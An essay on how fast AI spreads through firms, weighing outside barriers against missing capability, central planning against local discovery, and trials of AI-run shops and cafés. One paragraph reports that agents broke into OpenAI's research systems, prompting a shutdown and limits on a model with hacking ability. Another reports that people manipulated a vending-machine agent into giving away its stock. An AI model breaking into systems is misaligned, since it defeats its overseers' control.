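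A rewrite also deliberately keeps a program's behaviour the same. An insurer with completely new claims software could still have two supervisors checking every draft, much as the first electrified factories kept their shafts and belts. The new software would make a later reorganisation easier, but somebody would still have to plan the changes and persuade the staff to accept them.

AI companies send their own engineers to large customers to help with this work. Suppose a company has 500 such engineers and each spends six months with a customer, so they serve 1,000 customers a year. If agents wrote most of the code and cut each stay to six weeks, the same engineers could serve 4,000. But if two of the six months are spent waiting for departments to grant access and agree on who will approve payments, each stay would still take at least two months, and the engineers could serve at most 3,000.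 Engineer-days per customer would be a useful measure of how much of the installation work AI has taken over, but AI companies do not routinely publish it.

### AI laboratories as adopters

AI laboratories should be able to adopt AI faster than almost anyone else, because they build the models, their staff are expert users, and few outside rules apply to their research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, measures how far the company's researchers had adopted AI. The October and March figures in the table come from a summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the August figure comes from OpenAI's September report.

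| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

The success rates overstate progress if researchers also learned to choose more suitable tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. The growth in use is less ambiguous, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* confirms how fast it has been. Use can grow this fast when there are few obstacles, but other employers would have to pay for it. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, AI would cost $600,000 a year per employee, far more than most clerks earn. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it runs its own models.

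Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. Nobody outside a laboratory has to approve such work, so these failures mostly reflect the agents' current limitations.

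Heavy use of agents has not sped up AI development by nearly as much. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to other research. In its September report, OpenAI said it expects the tasks that agents do worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

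An AI laboratory sometimes has to slow its work because its models are too capable. On 20 July 2026, after agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its new model, Astra, because of early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. The restrictions delayed work with OpenAI's best model, but researchers gave most of that capacity to other models, so total use hardly changed.

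### Whether slow adoption shows missing capability

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks slow diffusion is an excuse for models that cannot yet do most jobs. If AI were as capable as a human employee, he argues, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. It could read a firm's messages and documents within minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had already learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, a problem they would not have with another copy of a model they already knew.

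If a clerk takes three months to learn a job, a firm that hires 100 clerks spends 25 years of working time on training. An AI system that needed the same three months would need them only once, because the firm could then copy the trained system. This is a good reason to expect fast adoption in any job where AI matches a person and the firm already knows how to use such a person.

Copying also makes mistakes more dangerous. If one of 100 clerks misunderstands a rule, about 1% of the claims that rule affects go wrong, but if the model misunderstands it, they all do. An employer might therefore want a longer trial for the model than for a new clerk. Human doctors and lawyers also have licences, and courts know whom to hold responsible for their errors. Hiring also does not reorganise a firm, so the insurer whose supervisors could check only 80 drafts a day would have gained nothing from ten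 more excellent clerks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI cannot overcome external limits just by improving, and that many of the limits on its power should be external. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

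In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work that nobody can specify, such as deciding what to do next, because handing it over would carry unknown risks. Benchmarks cannot settle this prediction because it is about what people will choose to allow.

Narayanan also disagrees with Patel about how AI would learn a job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he accepts that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each. But he thinks it will often have to learn inside real organisations, and that this sets the speed limit. Cotra asks whether training on games, code and simulations could carry over to work in those organisations. Narayanan agrees that if it did, that would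 be strong evidence against a speed limit.

The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If future models learn from as few examples as people do, they may not need long to learn a firm's work. Suppose an airline receives 200 difficult refund requests a day. An agent that needs 50,000 examples would wait 250 days for them, while one that needs 200 would wait a day. Needing fewer examples would not help when a result takes months to appear, such as the discovery that a refund was part of a fraud.

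Patel's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor lead to different predictions.

| Event | If missing capability is the main limit | If outside barriers are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A much better model appears | Use rises soon in most industries | Use rises mainly where nobody else has to agree |
| Rules or payments change, but models do not | Use hardly changes | Use changes quickly |
| A laboratory and a hospital have the same model | They hand over similar shares of the work it can do | The laboratory hands over far more |

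The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. Use of heart-plaque software jumped once insurers began paying for it, so a lack of capability probably wasn't what had held it back. But use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 among new and old customers alike, which fits an improvement in the product better than it fits firms gradually removing their internal barriers. Many radiologists also leave approved tools unused because each does so little, and a more capable product would help with that.

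Firms need few permissions to use AI in ordinary office work, so its shallow use there is probably due more to the limits of what models can do than to outside barriers. The delay in decisions such as diagnosis probably has more to do with those barriers. Patel's argument is harder to test if being as capable as an employee includes everything an employer might want, because any slow adoption would then count as proof that the model lacked some capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also harder to test if any remaining delay counts as a barrier. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how well a model does a particular job before looking at who uses it.

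That test may come soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Narayanan's exception for a sudden break does not quite cover this forecast, because they expect capability to grow continuously, though extremely steeply. If such AI arrives and offices still use it for a small part of their work several years later, Patel will have been wrong, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong if most offices hand over their work to it within a year or two.

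### How better models could slow adoption

Rapid AI progress gives firms a reason to put off large projects. Microsoft aims to replace a billion lines of old code by 2030, with a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a huge system in months, and warns that boards in government and finance may be tempted to delay modernisation until that is possible.

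Waiting can be sensible, within limits. Suppose a project costs C₀ = $1 million today and would yield g = $300,000 a year, and better AI makes the cost fall at a constant exponential rate δ. The firm should wait as long as the cost is falling by more than $300,000 a year. Ignoring interest, and if the cost is falling faster than that at the start, the best wait in years is

T = ln(δC₀/g)/δ.

| Fall in cost per year | Best time to wait | Cost when the firm starts |
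|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $1 million |
| 30% | 6 months | $841,000 |
| 50% | 14 months | $433,000 |
| 90% | 11 months | $130,000 |
| 99% | 7 months | $65,000 |

As the rate of progress rises, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens, because with fast progress the project soon becomes so cheap that waiting longer saves little. The best wait never exceeds 37% of the project's payback period at today's cost, or about 15 months here, however fast the cost falls. Expecting better models can therefore justify a pause, but it is a weak reason to wait many years. Managers who do not know when the next improvement will come may still wait too long, especially if each new model makes them expect another.

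A firm that redesigns its work around AI now may have to redesign it again later. If it spends $1 million on new procedures that save $300,000 a year, it needs three years and four months to recover the money. If a new kind of AI makes the procedures useless after two years, it loses $400,000. A firm that expects this will prefer cheap uses, such as giving its staff a chatbot. This may partly explain why so many firms have adopted AI without changing much about how they work.

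Some of the spending keeps its value when the model changes. An insurer can use its cleaned-up records, its access to the payment system and its 100,000 test claims with any later model. It is more likely to lose what it spent working around one model's weaknesses, for example on an extra check for a mistake that newer models no longer make.

Many large companies have not waited for better or cheaper agents. In McKinsey's survey, more of the largest organisations were scaling up agents than a year earlier, even though many must have only recently trained their staff to use chatbots. Smaller organisations showed no such increase. Some of them may have been waiting, but the survey does not separate them from firms that had no use for agents or nobody to install them.

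## Whether AI can replace decentralised discovery

AI can do much of the programming and paperwork of adoption, but somebody still has to decide what a firm should use it for. Users have mostly worked this out by experimenting themselves. The suggestion that AI could find these uses for them can mean three quite different things.

| Claim | Who chooses the use | Who tests it | What the AI needs |
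|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes uses | AI | The firm's staff | General knowledge and a description of the firm |
| AI runs the trials | AI, with or without staff | AI, on the firm's real work | Access to the firm's systems and customers |
| AI plans for whole industries | A few central AI systems | Hardly anyone locally | Enough knowledge to predict what will work at each firm |

A manager who asks a chatbot where the firm could save time is already using AI to suggest uses for AI. The firm still tests those ideas much as it did before, so better suggestions speed up decentralised discovery without replacing it. If AI ran the tests too, it would replace the people who experiment, but each firm would still have its own experiments. Only central planning would end most local trials.

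An AI system can be worse than a firm's staff at choosing what to try and still find successes at a lower average cost, if its trials are cheap enough. When a trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. The table uses invented figures.

| Kind of trial | Cost per trial | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose and test | $10,000 | 3% | $333,000 |
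| AI chooses and tests on old records | $500 | 0.5% | $100,000 |
| AI chooses, but the test needs real customers | $10,000 | 0.5% | $2 million |

AI could therefore outperform decentralised discovery by testing a very large number of ideas wherever old records are enough to test them. If a test needs real customers, AI has to choose which ideas to test about as well as the people who know the work.

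### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central body could replace decentralised decisions. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that factories and machines would have no genuine market prices without private ownership, so a planner could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Hayek answered that no board could gather what people on the spot know.

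*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation. It divides his problem into two limits: people cannot pass on much of what they know, and no single mind could process all of it if they did. AI loosens the first limit by digitising old records and picking up unwritten habits from recordings of experienced workers. It loosens the second because a model can read far more at once than a manager. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office may now know more from its sales data.

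But finding new uses also requires knowledge that nobody has yet. The dispatcher who tried a language model on drivers' delivery notes learned that it confused customers with similar names. No recording of her earlier work could have contained that fact, because she learned it only by trying the model. AI that records tacit knowledge can therefore collect what people already know, but someone or something still has to run trials to discover the rest.

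### When central control pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. All three can put effort into improving the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How much effort they make depends on what they would earn from it, which depends on who owns the cafés.

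Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's value, without such coordination, that the manager could still earn without headquarters. Apart from a part that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for a little more effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Headquarters never has less reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is better whenever

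λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could earn 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make their effort at least 60% more valuable to meet this condition. For a chain of N cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same 20%, λ has to exceed 6.0 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

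These conditions apply only if the managers' knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, local ownership is better in the same model, because it gives managers more reason to learn without reducing headquarters' reason to invest.

The historical examples support the model for businesses that already know what works. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a central system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. Both companies were running many copies of one proven business. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, and an industry that is still finding out what AI is good for fits that description.

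Central control can also reduce the number of discoveries, much as easy copying between firms does. A café manager has less reason to look for new uses of AI if head office owns the café and passes every good idea to the other branches.

Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its branches do is already in a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that only a chain could previously afford, which would increase the number of people able to run useful trials. Which effect is larger depends partly on access to the best models, which Goldfarb expects to be broad if several companies keep competing to supply them.

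### What AI companies can learn from their users

An AI company sees requests from far more workplaces than any of its customers does. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project points to the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day as a source of knowledge about society.

If an AI company handled 300 million conversations a day and one in 10 million involved a promising new use, it would see 30 examples a day, or about 11,000 a year, even if no single employer saw more than one. It could then suggest each use to every firm similar to the one where it arose. In Hayek's time, there was no way to collect scattered experience this cheaply.

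But a conversation usually shows what somebody tried, and much less often whether it worked. The company that supplied the dispatcher's model could see her upload the delivery notes, but not whether the customers later disputed their bills. If users mention the result in 1% of those 11,000 conversations, the company has about 110 results a year to learn from. The people who report back may also differ from those who gave up. Connecting agents to billing and sales systems would supply more results, if the firms that own those systems agree.

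Firms may have good reasons to refuse to share their usage data, because they can lose more by sharing the data as it becomes more valuable to a central system. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on companies whose workers and managers are all AI, predicts that data and industry-specific knowledge will become a firm's main advantage once anyone can copy skilled labour. A machine shop that believed this would not let its AI supplier pass its best methods to competitors.

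Sharing lessons is much easier within one firm. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what each one learns from customers, engineering decisions and markets. A lesson one copy learned in the morning could reach a million others by the afternoon. Patel also expects such firms to copy whole teams that have worked well and put the copies on many projects at once.

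He gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also accepts that they would still need an outside test of success, which profits and losses provide in a market economy, because a very large firm's internal plans could otherwise drift from what customers want. Even in his scenario, then, customers' choices would determine which uses were worth finding.

Extra copies also add little if they all try the same things, as when 200 firms share 20 ideas. In a passage quoted on his website, Patel suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would notice anything important the others had missed. A reader replied that many jobs have a long tail of unusual situations, so even the billionth copy might learn something in research or physical work.

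If most lessons apply across an industry, a central system could learn the good uses of AI from a few thousand sites and share them with the rest. But it would have to keep running trials nearly everywhere if many valuable lessons are local.

### What summaries leave out

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price, a census category and a language model's internal picture of a subject are all summaries that leave something out. Developers train models to do well on average, so they do better in common situations at the expense of rare ones. A model may also give no sign that a case is unlike anything in its training data.

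New uses of AI start out as rare cases, which language models may miss when they summarise data. Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Daniel Berliner on public comments about proposed policies, in which language models grouped common opinions well but were weak at spotting the rare and unexpected ones, which are often the most worth reading. An AI company that summarised its usage data in the same way would learn that many people draft emails, but could miss the one dispatcher who had found a better use for the AI.

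People also change what they report once a central system uses it to judge them. Chinese leaders rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials manipulated the statistics. If a hospital group used AI to rank its hospitals by how many good uses they had found, managers would learn to write reports that scored well, and head office might still not know which uses worked, even with more information than ever.

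Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI eases Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge. A large organisation often does not know what its own staff know, and a language model can connect papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida. But they reject the idea that a better model could settle conflicts between goals. A hospital has to weigh cost, waiting times and safety against one another, and no amount of data determines how much of one it should give up for another.

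Their essay is mostly about government, and it doesn't estimate how much AI misses compared with people. Managers overlook rare cases too, and they read far fewer reports than an AI system can. Such a system can also search for unusual cases instead of summarising the common ones. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, so it can produce something new when it can check the answer. The argument is therefore more convincing about noticing something new in poor data than about novelty in general.

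### Whether faster learning reduces the need for experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to interact with people and organisations, or even experiment on them, to go beyond existing human knowledge. In the passage the AI Futures Project quotes, they see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" because such experiments have social costs. The AI Futures Project again answers that future systems will need fewer examples.

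| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| What slows learning about people and organisations? | The social costs of experiments | AI's need for many examples |
| Can better AI remove the limit? | No, because societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let experiments expand rapidly | Largely, by learning more from each example |
| How can AI gain social knowledge? | Through interactions with people and organisations, or experiments on them | As skilled people do, by reading history, talking to people and occasionally experimenting |

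A regional hospital is a good test of both positions. Suppose 30 patients go home each day, and many wait hours in bed for their medicines or transport. AI might predict a day ahead who will be ready to leave, so staff can arrange these early and free the beds sooner. To find this use and show that it was worthwhile, a system would have to take six steps.

| Step | Can the AI simulate it? | Reason |
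|---|---|---|
| Propose the use | Yes | Hospital records and other hospitals' experience suggest it |
| Check the predictions | Yes | Past records show when each patient left |
| Estimate how many beds it would free | Partly | The estimate has to assume how staff will respond |
| See whether nurses and pharmacists act on the predictions | No | They may ignore them, perhaps for reasons nobody has recorded |
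| Check that patients don't leave too early | No | Some will return over the following 30 days |
| See whether the free beds earn money | Partly | Contracts set the payment per patient, but not how many patients come |

The safety check takes the longest. Suppose 15% of patients normally return within 30 days, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups whose average rate is p, researchers need about

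n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

patients in each group. That comes to roughly 5,400 per group, which is a year's worth of patients for this hospital. If the new routine really does raise the rate to 17%, the trial itself will cause about 108 additional readmissions. This is the kind of social cost that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Learning from fewer examples would help little here. A model that needed 500 past hospital stays instead of 50,000 to predict departures would save no time if the hospital already had all 50,000 on file. The safety trial is long because patients vary by chance, so even a perfect learner would need many patients. If a system could predict who would return anyway, and its predictions explained a tenth of the variation, the trial could be about a tenth smaller.

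Running the trial in many places at once would help much more. Fifty hospitals of the same size could enrol enough patients in about a week and have the answer 30 days later. A central AI system coordinating them would have an advantage over a hospital working alone. But the result would be an average, and a hospital whose patients have little care at home might see readmissions rise even if the others didn't. That hospital would still need a year of its own data to find this out with the same certainty.

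The AI Futures Project could fairly reply that hospital managers don't normally wait for 10,000 patients before changing a routine. They watch for a few weeks and use their judgment, and an AI with better judgment could do the same. That would make discovery fast, but even that AI could not detect a two-point rise in readmissions from a few weeks of observation.

A machine shop faces far fewer social obstacles if it wants to test whether AI-written quotes win more orders. It risks some lost sales but needs nobody's permission. Yet a small firm may have too few customers to learn quickly. If the shop sends 20 quotes a week, it would need almost eight months to detect a rise in its success rate from 25% to 35%.

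### Businesses that AI has run

Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run real businesses, has produced much of the public evidence on whether AI can conduct its own trials. In an early trial, an agent ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people there quickly manipulated the agent, which ended up giving away its stock.

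The San Francisco shop opened in April 2026, and an agent called Luna handles its hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Its odd collection of goods included four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). A reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

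Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with a budget of $21,000. It was run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup.

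Mona made some of its worst mistakes because it did not know the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Anyone in the café could have told Mona about the missing stove, since this was not tacit knowledge, but Mona did not know it needed to ask.

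A central planner would face the same difficulty at thousands of sites. Better memory would help an agent avoid repeating such mistakes, and an Andon Labs employee blamed many of the strange orders on Mona forgetting what it had already bought. But time alone did not make the café profitable. In November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in sales (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

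In these experiments, people had already decided what kind of business the AI would run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, let three leading models choose. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help, using bank accounts, payment systems and web hosting. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and any product a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

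| Model | Sales at its five businesses | Businesses with no sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 5 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 1 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 4 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742. Astra came first by average profit without selling anything, because it spent the least. A model that did nothing would have beaten every competitor, so the ranking over such a short period is weak evidence of which models find good ideas. Claude did far better by sales. Its businesses included one that sold printed funeral programmes and another that offered next-day translations, and there was at least some demand for each.

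These results count against the claim that current AI can find profitable uses with no local help. They are weak evidence about what it could do with more time, since most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours. None of the experiments compared the AI with a person who had the same budget and premises. Starting a shop also differs from finding uses for AI inside a hospital, which already has patients, records and staff who can correct the AI.

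The startup field experiment is more relevant to AI that proposes uses, because founders who already had access to AI tools still got new ideas from other companies' examples. They could have asked a chatbot for similar examples, but nobody measured whether they did or how good its answers were.

### Findings that would decide between the two sides

Each of the three claims needs its own test.

| Claim | Finding in favour | Finding against |
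|---|---|---|
| AI proposes uses | Firms that receive AI's proposals have more profitable uses a year later than similar firms with the same tools | They have no more, or staff replaced most of the proposals |
| AI runs the trials | AI finds more lasting uses per dollar than staff do, counting the cost of its mistakes | Uses that pass its cheap tests usually fail with real customers |
| AI plans for whole industries | AI predicts which uses will pay at particular firms, before any local trial, at least as well as their staff | Its predictions suit the average firm but stay worse than the staff's, even as models improve |

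Researchers could test the first claim by repeating the startup experiment and adding a group that gets suggestions from AI instead of examples from other companies. If this group found as many uses as the founders who heard the examples, AI could replace at least that way of spreading ideas. Established firms would be a harder test than startups because they have more unrecorded routines.

To test whether AI can replace decentralised discovery, researchers need to seal predictions before anyone acts on them. Suppose that, for each of 200 machine shops, an AI system and the shop's staff each name the five uses of AI most likely to be profitable there. The shops then try all of the uses, and independent accountants measure the profit a year later. If 30 of the staff's 1,000 choices succeeded and 60 of the AI system's did, that would be strong evidence that central knowledge can replace local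 knowledge, provided the system had never had an agent in any of the shops. If 10 of the system's choices succeeded, the shops would do better to keep choosing for themselves, though they might still want AI to run the trials.
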